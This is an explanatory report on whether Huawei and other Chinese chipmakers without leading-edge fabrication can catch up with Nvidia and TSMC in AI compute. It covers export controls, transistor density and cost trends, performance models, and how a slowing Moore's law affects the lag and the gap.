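# Catching up in AI compute without leading-edge chip fabrication

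## Who lacks leading-edge fabrication, and how catching up is measured

AI compute is the capacity to do the arithmetic that AI models need, both in training and in use. It comes from specialised processors called AI chips, which companies install in data centres by the thousand. Nvidia, an American firm that designs chips but does not manufacture them, accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all advanced AI chips, both Nvidia's and its rivals'.

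A chip designer that TSMC is not allowed to serve has to use a less advanced factory, so its chips hold fewer transistors in the same area. The main case today is the Chinese company Huawei. Its manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), lacks the machines TSMC uses to print its finest circuits. For Huawei, catching up means getting a comparable amount of computing from worse transistors through cleverer design, larger systems, more chips or more electricity. How close it has come depends a good deal on which measure is used.

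### Inside an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or a package, which is the finished device and may hold several dies.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes three stages of chip manufacture. Designers first draw up a circuit for a specific factory process. The factory then prints many copies of that circuit onto a silicon wafer, usually 300 mm across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, develops the pattern and etches away the exposed material. Finally, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into dies, tests them and mounts the ones that work. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and it is lower for large dies because each has more area where a stray defect can land.

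An AI package combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the data. HBM consists of stacked memory dies, which sit beside the logic dies on an interposer, a slab of silicon carrying thousands of very fine wires. Keeping the memory close reduces the time the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. An AI chip's speed depends on how many operations it can perform each second and how many bytes it can move in and out of memory each second (its memory bandwidth). Which of these is the limit depends on the task. When a language model processes a long prompt, it performs many operations for every byte it fetches, so arithmetic tends to be the limit. While generating its answer, it has to read its stored parameters repeatedly, so bandwidth usually matters more.

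A single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 mm², so designers who want more silicon in a package put several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large dies with eight stacks of HBM, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. The chips connected by a system's fastest network form its scale-up domain. In Nvidia's current racks, this domain has 72 chips. Each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others but only about 100 to a chip in another rack.

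### Nodes, density and number formats

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. The nanometres in its name once referred to the size of features on the chip but no longer measure any part of the transistor. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, suggest reading "3 nm" as the name of a generation, like "5G". Even specialists can use these labels inconsistently. Epoch AI calls SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, a 7 nm node in one passage and a 5–7 nm equivalent in another.

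Transistor density, measured in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), is a better guide. SMIC's N+3 reaches 113 MTr/mm², while TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia's Rubin generation will use, reaches roughly 224. These figures still need some care, since density varies with the kind of circuit counted.

Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer circuits. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light, and the better "immersion" models sharpen the image by placing a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which they produce by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which cost $150 million to $400 million each, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). SMIC has none, but it was selling 7 nm chips in 2022 because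 a DUV machine can print one layer in several passes (multi-patterning), though this takes longer and lowers yield.

Arithmetic speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and a petaFLOP/s is a million billion of these. A FLOP/s figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits used for each number (16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4). Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, performs 1 petaFLOP/s at FP8 and 2 at FP4. Comparing one chip's FP4 figure with another's FP8 figure can therefore make the first chip look twice as fast as it would if both were measured at the same precision.

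Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and performs 1,979 teraFLOP/s at FP8. Dividing another chip's FP8 speed by that number gives its H100-equivalent, which is about 0.5 for the 950DT. For Huawei's older Ascend 910C, which has no FP8 mode, Epoch AI compares FP16 speeds. The unit is useful for totals but crude, because it leaves out memory, networking, software and any unusually fast FP4 mode.

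### Who can make the chips, and what the controls forbid

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all have leading-edge processes of the 3 nm generation, but TSMC makes nearly all the AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the HBM. Those without leading-edge fabrication include SMIC and the Chinese designers that cannot freely order from TSMC, the largest of which is Huawei. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are expanding production of their own AI chips and compete with Huawei for scarce Chinese memory.

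Government controls explain much of this division. Exporters need a licence to ship controlled goods to organisations on the United States' Entity List, which includes Huawei and SMIC. Later rules were not limited to named companies (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

| Date | Control | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands bans exports of EUV machines to China | American Enterprise Institute |
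| May 2020 | The US extends its controls to any factory, anywhere, that uses American technology to make chips for Huawei | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them | Congressional Research Service |
| May–June 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands announce controls of their own on key chipmaking equipment | Grunewald and Phenicie |
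| October 2023 | The US adds chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just below the 2022 limits | Congressional Research Service |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands widens its controls on immersion DUV machines | American Enterprise Institute |
| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM for the whole of China, along with tools for multi-patterning | Congressional Research Service |

These controls vary widely in strictness. The EUV ban leaves SMIC with no legal supplier of EUV machines, but the DUV controls are looser. Chinese buyers took 70 percent of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2024, according to the American Enterprise Institute, which argues for stricter rules. ASML also still services many of the machines already in China. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Dutch and Japanese controls on advanced Chinese factories are less strict than the American ones.

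The United States has recently loosened its policy on exporting finished chips to China. Until January 2026, it reviewed exports of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, with a presumption of denial that in practice amounted to a ban. A rule of 15 January 2026 introduced case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, accompanied by a 25 percent tariff (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). That policy was still in place in early December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

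Congress may tighten the rules again. The annual defence bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December 2026, when the House had yet to vote on it. The bill also contains a softened form of the MATCH Act, a proposal to make allies restrict more chipmaking equipment, which the Dutch government opposes. The version of the act described in EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) would cover immersion DUV machines and their servicing, and give allies 150 days to comply.

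### Four yardsticks

One can compare Huawei with Nvidia by individual chip, by whole system, by cost per unit of computing, or by how much computing capacity each company produces in a year. A company that has to fit a model onto a fixed number of chips will care about the individual chip, while a government that wants its whole AI industry supplied will care more about annual output.

The size of the gap between the Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300, a late member of the Blackwell generation, depends heavily on what is measured. Both are current products. The first cluster of 950DTs began work in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At FP4, the B300 performs 13.5 petaFLOP/s and the 950DT performs 2, a factor of 6.75. The B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth, at 8 terabytes a second against 4.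 Seven 950DTs would roughly match one B300 in arithmetic and have 3.5 times its memory bandwidth.

Comparing systems reverses the result. Huawei plans to ship a SuperPoD, a scale-up domain of up to 8,192 chips, in the last quarter of 2026. Based on the sum of its chips' peak speeds, it would have about 17 times the FP4 throughput of Nvidia's 72-chip rack and, if every chip is a 950DT, 57 times the memory bandwidth. These totals overstate Huawei's advantage, because a customer can buy a hundred Nvidia racks, and chips at opposite ends of a SuperPoD communicate through shared and possibly congested links. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best, but notes that the company has not published the network measurements needed to determine how well.

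A third way to measure the gap is performance per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT sells for about half the price of Nvidia's B300. At half the price, the 950DT would match the B300 on bandwidth per dollar but trail by a factor of 3.4 on arithmetic per dollar. Huawei is much further behind in annual production. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in H100-equivalents.

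All of these figures are theoretical. Real workloads reach only part of a system's maximum arithmetic speed, and that part, called utilisation, depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which one type of Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Changing the program on identical hardware therefore made almost as much difference as the gap in FP4 speed between the 950DT and the B300.

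The Chinese developer MiniMax says its M4 model produces as many tokens per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT as rival models do on Nvidia's GB300 systems (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware, because the models also differ. If the claim is accurate, M4's design probably explains part of the result, since the 950DT has only half the bandwidth of the GB300.

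### Lag and gap

How far a follower is behind can be measured by the lag, which is the number of years between the leader and the follower reaching the same level, or by the gap, which is the ratio of their levels at one moment. Huawei's 950DT has about half the FP8 speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and similar memory bandwidth, so Huawei's lag in chip performance is about four years. The gap is 6.75 at FP4, meaning that Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT.

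If the leader's performance multiplies by *g* every year and the follower stays *L* years behind on the same path, the performance gap is *g* to the power *L*. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which compounds to 6.6 over four years. This is close to 6.75 partly by luck, since most of the chips behind that trend have no FP4 mode. The formula shows why the gap can change while the lag stays the same. If the leader's performance starts doubling every year, a four-year lag produces a gap of 16. Epoch AI expects a similar pattern, with a lag of three to four years until at least 2030 and a gap that reaches about 17.5 in 2027. If the leader slows down, the same lag produces a smaller gap.

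The lag in years can shrink while the performance gap grows. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 with a memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Nvidia passed 8 terabytes a second with Blackwell in late 2024, so Huawei's lag in memory bandwidth would drop from about four years to little more than two. But Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has 22 terabytes a second, so the gap would grow from a factor of 2 to 2.3.

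The lag also differs between parts of the industry. SMIC began volume production on a 7 nm process in 2023, five years after TSMC, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's dates.

### Computing from abroad

A country can have far more computing power than its factories produce. Chinese firms can apply to buy H200s, and they can rent foreign chips in data centres outside China, which the Congressional Research Service listed as an open route in 2025. Some also obtain chips illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that domestic products will make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

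All this computing power is useful for training models, but none of it counts as catching up in chip production. A supplier's government can cut off access to it, and SMIC learns nothing from it about making better transistors.

Huawei's chip output for 2025 overstates what Chinese factories could have made by themselves, because it includes the Ascend 910C, the company's leading product that year, which contains foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo, and stockpiled foreign memory before the American restrictions took effect.

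## What each new process node still adds

How much Huawei loses by staying on SMIC's older processes depends on how much better newer transistors are. For decades, each new node made transistors smaller, faster, cheaper and less power-hungry. The gains are now smaller and less even, and analysts disagree about whether new nodes still make transistors cheaper.

### Why shrinking once improved everything

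In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. The doubling time has since lengthened to about three years, according to Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore’s Law*.

Moore's law describes only the number of transistors on a chip. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors also work better. Dividing every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor *k* makes it switch *k* times as fast. The energy of each switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of *k*³. Because the transistor switches *k* times as often, its power falls by a factor of *k*². Its area also falls by a factor of *k*², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. With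 *k* = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors and runs 1.4 times as fast without getting hotter. A wafer cost more to process at the new node, but the number of transistors on it grew faster than its price.

Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. Below a certain voltage, a transistor no longer turns off completely and leaks current even when idle. Density kept rising, and heat rose with it. TSMC's guide to its processes, *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, lists its 7 nm process (N7) as having three times the logic density of its 16 nm process and using 55 percent less power at the same speed. A square millimetre of N7 logic therefore uses about 1.35 times as much power as a square millimetre of 16 nm logic at the same clock speed. Under Dennard scaling, it would have used about 40 percent less than the 16 nm logic.

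### Density and price from 90 nm to 3 nm

Stratechery's estimates for TSMC show how density and price have moved together. The 3 nm generation appears twice because TSMC replaced its first version, N3B, with the more practical N3E.

| Node | Year | Density (MTr/mm²) | Price per wafer | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 3.4 | $1,650 | $6.87 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 5.6 | $1,937 | $4.89 |
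| 40 nm | 2008 | 9.8 | $2,274 | $3.28 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 16.6 | $2,891 | $2.46 |
| 20 nm | 2014 | 20.9 | $3,677 | $2.49 |
| 16 nm | 2015 | 28.9 | $3,984 | $1.95 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | 52.5 | $5,992 | $1.61 |
| 7 nm | 2019 | 91.2 | $9,346 | $1.45 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 138.2 | $16,988 | $1.74 |
| 3 nm (N3B) | 2023 | 197.0 | $20,000 | $1.44 |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 2023 | 215.6 | $20,000 | $1.31 |

Over these 19 years density rose 63-fold and the wafer price twelvefold, so the price per transistor fell by about four-fifths. It rose only at 20 nm, when TSMC had to start multi-patterning, and at 5 nm, when it had to buy EUV machines. Both times, the price fell at the next node by more than it had risen, because the new technique allowed much denser circuits. TSMC's original 7 nm process used no EUV and still produced cheaper transistors than 10 nm, so DUV lithography does not by itself make a 7 nm chip uneconomic.

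These prices are rough. Stratechery claims only that its older figures are roughly right, and its wafer prices from 16 nm to 5 nm are identical to those that CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, calculated with a cost model in 2020. The last column also divides the wafer price by the number of transistors that would fit on a 300 mm wafer, which assumes that no die is defective and no area is wasted at the edge.

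The 20 percent rise in cost per transistor at 5 nm depends on the density assumed. From the same wafer prices, CSET calculated a cost of $233 for a large chip on 7 nm and $238 on 5 nm, a rise of only 2 percent. TSMC had announced that 5 nm would fit 1.84 times as much logic into the same area, which would have made a 5 nm transistor about 1 percent cheaper than a 7 nm one. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) puts the real density gain closer to 52 percent, and Stratechery's figures agree.

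### N2, A16 and A14

TSMC began volume production of its 2 nm process, N2, in 2025. Its process names then switch from nanometres to ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), so A16 follows N2 and its variant N2P. The table below shows TSMC's own comparisons. A designer can take the full gain in the speed column, the full gain in the power column, or part of each.

| Change of process | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Density | Production |
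|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | up to +30% | −55% | 3× logic | 2018 |
| N3E to N2 | +15% | −30% | over 1.15× chip | 2025 |
| N3E to N2P | +18% | −36% | 1.2× logic, 1.15× chip | 2026 (planned) |
| N2P to A16 | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to 1.1× chip | 2026 (planned) |
| N2 to A14 | up to +15% | up to −30% | over 1.2× logic | 2028 (planned) |

Gains in logic density have slowed the most. The first row spans two generations, each of which multiplied logic density by about 1.7, compared with 1.2 for N2. At N2's rate of 1.2-fold in two years, logic density would take more than seven years to double. TSMC's roadmap shows no quick recovery, since A13, which TSMC (2026) has scheduled for 2029, takes up 6 percent less area than A14. Power savings have held up better, and a 30 percent saving is worth a lot to data centre operators.

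A16 gets much of its improvement from moving the wires that supply power to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front for signal wires. TSMC measured gains of up to 10 percent in density and speed over N2P on an Arm processor core (VLSI Symposium, 2026).

Mixing sources can easily overstate the density gain from N3E to N2. The analysis firm TechInsights estimates N2's density at about 313 million transistors per square millimeter, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. Stratechery's table lists 215.6 million for N3E. Together, these figures imply a 45 percent improvement, more than twice what TSMC claims, but they almost certainly assume different mixes of circuits.

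Very little of this has reached AI customers yet. N2 accounted for 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026). The company also reported a gross margin of 67.7 percent, which matters for the cost argument below.

### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

TSMC's "chip" density figures are lower than its logic density figures because a real chip also contains analog circuits and SRAM (static random-access memory). SRAM is the small, fast memory on the logic die that holds data the arithmetic units are about to use. Most designs store each bit in a cell of six transistors.

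TSMC's densest SRAM cell measured 0.021 µm² at 5 nm. N3B shrank it by 5 percent, but N3E returned it to 0.021 µm², as WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported. A later TSMC paper puts the N2 cell at 0.021 µm² as well, although Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* had given 0.0175 µm². Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* reports that N2's memory arrays are still about 10 percent denser because TSMC reduced the area of the circuits around the cells.

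Other kinds of memory cell have not shrunk much more. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) summarises data from the chip designer MediaTek, in which logic area fell by 40 percent between 5 nm and N2. Eight-transistor cells shrank by 18 percent, and a faster type of six-transistor cell by 2 percent.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, Daryl Seitzer of the design-software company Synopsys attributes the difficulty to the cell's design, which must meet conflicting requirements for reading and writing. The transistors that give access to the cell have to overpower the stored bit during a write but leave it undisturbed during a read. Random differences between very small transistors make it harder to meet both requirements in every cell of a large array.

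Memory cells have shrunk little since 7 nm, which helps a follower. TSMC's 7 nm cell measured 0.027 µm² (Jones, 2025, *IEDM 2025*), only 29 percent larger than the N2 cell. With the surrounding circuits included, an N2 array holds about 1.5 times as many bits per square millimetre as a 7 nm array. N3E logic is already 2.4 times as dense as 7 nm logic. A chip designer limited to 7 nm therefore gives up far more arithmetic than on-chip memory.

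### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Some engineers think the cost per transistor stopped falling long ago. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google has presented data in which it stays flat from 28 nm onwards, supporting a 2014 analysis by the chip executive Zvi Or-Bach. Stratechery's prices per transistor fall by almost half over the same nodes. Patel and Ahmad's estimates are between the two. They estimated that an N3E wafer costs about 35 percent more than a 5 nm one. Pure logic becomes up to 56 percent denser, so a dollar buys about 15 percent more transistors, which they call the weakest improvement from a major node in over 50 years. A typical chip, which also contains SRAM and analog circuits, becomes only 30 percent denser, so its cost per transistor hardly changes.

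At N2 the sum is simpler. Chip density rises by about 15 percent, so transistors get cheaper only if the wafer price rises by less than that. If a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000, the break-even price for N2 is $23,000. Press reports fall on both sides of this line:

- Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* relays reports of up to $30,000 for N2, which would make each transistor about 30 percent dearer, and up to $45,000 for what is probably A16.
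- PhoneArena, a weaker source, reports $22,000 to $24,000, which would leave the price per transistor roughly flat.

Jones, who works on cost models at TechInsights, doubts both the $30,000 figure and the $20,000 starting point. He concluded from TSMC's accounts that customers buying 3 nm wafers in volume paid thousands of dollars less than $20,000. If they paid $17,000, for example, the break-even price would fall to about $19,600, and even the lowest price reported in the press would make transistors more expensive.

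Prices are also a poor guide to manufacturing costs, because TSMC keeps more than two-thirds of its revenue as gross profit. The company reportedly plans to raise base prices on its advanced nodes by 5 to 10 percent in 2027, and to charge a further 10 to 15 percent to customers who want extra capacity for high-performance chips. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) cites demand and new investment, as well as rising costs, as reasons. The price increase would make a 3 nm transistor more expensive even if TSMC made it the same way.

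Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, tries to model the cost itself, and estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16. The 5 nm figure is three times Stratechery's, at least partly because Bajarin allows for the many large dies that fail and for the lower density of real designs. He attributes the increase from 5 nm to A16 to yield and to more expensive factories. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16, where TSMC can reuse less of its old equipment. The model is proprietary, and Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the exact numbers.

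Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities: launch prices or volume prices, price or cost, pure logic or whole chips, all dies or only working ones. For large AI dies, which are the most affected by defects, the case that cost per transistor is rising at N2 and A16 seems stronger. Nvidia will still buy these wafers for their speed and power savings. But if transistors are no longer getting cheaper at TSMC, its new nodes no longer widen SMIC's disadvantage in cost per transistor.

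### How much of the gain reaches an AI program

Better transistors speed up a program only where transistors are what holds it back. *Defying Moore*, an article in the journal *Communications of the ACM*, builds a simple model of this. (It also simulates a specialised 12 nm chip, but the model concerns only the manufacturing process.)

The model splits a program's running time on the older chip into three shares that add up to 1. In the share *r*_c, arithmetic speed is the limit. In *r*_bw, the limit is memory bandwidth. In *r*_l it is latency, meaning delays in small or irregular operations that never fill the chip. Suppose a newer chip handles these parts *s*_c, *s*_bw and *s*_l times as fast. Each part then takes its old share of the time divided by its speedup, and the speedup of the whole program is the old total, 1, divided by the new one:

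speedup = 1 / (*r*_bw/*s*_bw + *r*_c/*s*_c + *r*_l/*s*_l)

This is a version of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a program that do not get faster limit how much faster the whole program can run.

To compare 12 nm with 3 nm, the article assumes a die of about 800 mm² at both nodes. The 3 nm die has room for 6.7 times as much arithmetic circuitry and runs at 2.165 times the clock speed, so *s*_c is 14.5. Both chips use the same HBM, so *s*_bw is 1. Extra circuitry helps with latency, but less than proportionally. Taking the square root of 6.7 gives an *s*_l of about 2.6. For large language models the article uses *r*_c = 0.64, *r*_l = 0.1 and *r*_bw = 0.26:

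0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.1/2.6 = 0.260 + 0.044 + 0.038 ≈ 0.343

The speedup is 1/0.343, or about 2.9, whereas three generations of doubling would have given 8. Waiting for memory now takes up three-quarters of the remaining time, and even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the speedup only to about 3.35. From 7 nm to 3 nm, which is closer to the gap between SMIC and TSMC, the article's estimate is a speedup of 1.45. If that is right, a 7 nm chip is only about 30 percent slower than an equally large 3 nm chip.

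The article checks the formula against two Nvidia chips, the 12 nm V100 and the 7 nm A100. It measures the time shares of six AI programs on the V100, takes *s*_c and *s*_bw from the two chips' specifications, and compares the predicted speedups with measured ones. For BERT, an early language model, the predicted speedup was 2.3 and the measured speedup was 2.1. The predictions for four other programs were within 18 percent of the measurements. The prediction for DLRM, a recommendation model, was much too high, at 1.8 compared with a measured 1.2.

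This supports the formula but not the inputs for 3 nm. The A100's memory is about 1.7 times as fast as the V100's, so the test did not assume equal bandwidth. It also used an *s*_c of 2.6, taken from the real chips, while the article's scaling rules would give about 3.4 for the same change of node. Nvidia evidently did not use all of the improvement in transistors for arithmetic.

### Changing the assumptions

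Power is one likely reason. In the article's scaling table, a 3 nm transistor uses 0.43 times as much power as a 12 nm one, so a die with 6.7 times as many transistors would use 2.9 times the power at the same clock speed. Holding power constant would limit *s*_c to about 2.3 and reduce the overall speedup from 2.9 to 1.7. Nvidia has avoided part of this limit by letting power rise from 300 watts for a V100 to 1,000 or more for a Blackwell package.

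The assumption of a single die is also outdated. Blackwell already has two, and TSMC plans a package for 2028 that holds about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of HBM. A follower can also add dies, so the price of silicon matters as much as its speed. In the article's table, a 3 nm wafer costs 2.62 times as much as a 12 nm wafer and 1.55 times as much as a 7 nm wafer. If 3 nm is only 1.45 times as fast as 7 nm, a dollar spent on 3 nm wafers would buy about 6 percent less performance than one spent on 7 nm wafers, leaving aside yield, memory, packaging and electricity.

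But 1.45 is probably too low for arithmetic-heavy work. The formula uses time shares from the older chip, whereas the article's 0.64 is for a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100. If arithmetic took up 64 percent of the newer chip's time, the 12 nm chip would take 9.8 times as long to do the same job. Shares measured on real chips give less extreme results. BERT spent 72 percent of its time on the V100 doing arithmetic, which gives a speedup of 3.2, close to the published 2.9.

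At 7 nm the difference matters more. The published speedup of 1.45 from 7 nm to 3 nm implies that a 7 nm chip spends about half its time waiting for memory. In the article's measurements, an A100 running BERT spends 17 percent of its time that way, because Nvidia had increased bandwidth along with arithmetic. Starting from the A100's shares, the speedup is about 2.5. That may still be somewhat too high, since the article counts an operation as limited by arithmetic even if it keeps only 20 percent of the chip's matrix units busy.

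Equal memory is the least realistic assumption for Huawei. It is still largely true, as the article argues, that HBM does not require an advanced logic process. The newest generation, HBM4, places its memory dies on a base die made with a logic process, but Ahmad and colleagues note that SK Hynix uses TSMC's 12 nm process for this. Huawei's difficulty is getting good HBM at all, and its 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. The table below keeps the older chip's time shares fixed and gives the newer chip faster memory.

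| Time shares on the older chip | Newer chip's bandwidth | Speedup, 12 nm to 3 nm | Speedup, 7 nm to 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | equal | 2.9 | 1.45 |
| As published | 2× | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| As published | 4× | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| BERT, as measured | equal | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| BERT, as measured | 2× | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Limited by memory alone | 2× | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With the published shares, a twofold difference in bandwidth slows a 7 nm follower more than its older transistors do, but the transistors matter more with BERT's measured shares. The last row approximates a language model generating text one token at a time, where the newer chip is faster because of its memory and its process node makes almost no difference.

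## Whether slower progress shrinks the lead

If each new process node adds less than the one before, a company stuck on old nodes should fall behind more slowly. People in the chip industry have made this argument about China since at least 2020. It holds fairly well for transistor density, where TSMC's slowdown has kept the gap with SMIC at about a factor of 2, but not yet for AI chips, because most of Nvidia's gains since 2012 came from something other than smaller transistors.

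### The argument and its converse

Chiang Shang-yi, TSMC's former head of research and development, argues in Nikkei Asia's *The great nanometer chip race* (2023) that the slowdown of Moore's law will probably give those behind, such as China, a chance to catch up. In 2009 he warned TSMC that such a slowdown might come, and persuaded it to spend $100 million on packaging. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights compares chipmakers to runners and says the others draw level once the fastest can go no faster. Wu Hanming of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a former vice president of SMIC, calls the situation "a good opportunity for China".

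Some people who hold this view also expect competition to move to techniques in which the leaders have a smaller head start. Yukio Sakamoto, a Japanese memory executive who had joined China's Tsinghua Unigroup, argued this in Caixin Global's *Semiconductor Tech Trends Favor China in the Long Term* (2020). His best example is flash memory, which stores the photos on a phone. Manufacturers stopped shrinking its transistors and instead stacked them in layers, which did not require EUV. Typical transistor sizes rose from 14 nm back to 22–32 nm. Yangtze Memory, a Unigroup affiliate, announced a 128-layer chip in 2020, when the most advanced chips had 96 to 128 layers.

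Others doubt that followers gain much from such a shift. In a 2021 TechNode article, the chip analyst Jan-Peter Kleinhans argues that nobody gets a fresh start. Improving chips without smaller transistors takes closer cooperation between designers, factories and packaging plants, so experience still counts. Stewart Randall of the consultancy Intralink expects a fresh start but sees no particular area where China has an advantage.

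After the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery that they would do little damage at first, because a country cut off from new chips can still use the ones it has. In his view, the controls would work only if the chips of five or ten years later were much faster and cheaper. If progress stopped, the United States would have given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry and gained little in return.

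### How a slowdown changes the gap

Doubling times are easier to compare than yearly growth factors. If the leader's performance doubles every *T* years, then for a follower *L* years behind

gap = 2^(*L*/*T*)

The table below applies this to several doubling times. The third row uses Stratechery's estimate of the recent pace of Moore's law, and the last assumes that logic density keeps growing only as fast as it did with N2.

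| What is doubling | Doubling time | Gap at a 2-year lag | Gap at a 4-year lag | Gap at a 6-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips (FP16) | 1.43 years | 2.6 | 7.0 | 18 |
| Transistors per chip, Moore's 1975 forecast | 2 years | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Transistors per chip, recent pace | 3 years | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips | 3.41 years | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
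| Logic density at N2's rate | 7.6 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Suppose a follower stays four years behind while the leader's doubling time lengthens from 1.43 years to 3. The leader's advantage then falls from a factor of 7 to a factor of 2.5. This takes four years, because the follower first has to repeat the progress the leader made before slowing down. After two years, the leader is still ahead by a factor of about 4.2.

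The lag shrinks only if the follower makes the same advance in less time than the leader took. A leader might spend five years on a new node because it has to invent the technique. A follower that can buy the finished machines and hire experienced engineers might need only two, which would cut its lag by three years. A slowdown by the leader therefore helps the follower most when the follower does not face the same obstacle.

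Thompson has a different case in mind, in which the follower stops progressing. Each year without progress adds a year to its lag. After five years, the gap has grown 11-fold if the leader doubles every 1.43 years, but only 3.2-fold if the leader doubles every three years. Slower progress by the leader weakens the effect of the controls, as Thompson says, but the follower still falls further behind.

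### How fast Nvidia's chips improve

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures doubling times for Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip the company adapted for AI. It uses the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. For each specification, it fits a straight line to the natural logarithm of the value against the year. A slope of *β* means the specification grows by a factor of *e*^*β* a year and doubles every ln 2/*β* years. The paper repeats this analysis for a smaller group containing the fastest chips of each year.

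| Specification | Yearly growth, all chips | Doubling time, all chips | Doubling time, fastest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 arithmetic | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Power | 4.6% | about 15 years | 8.45 years |

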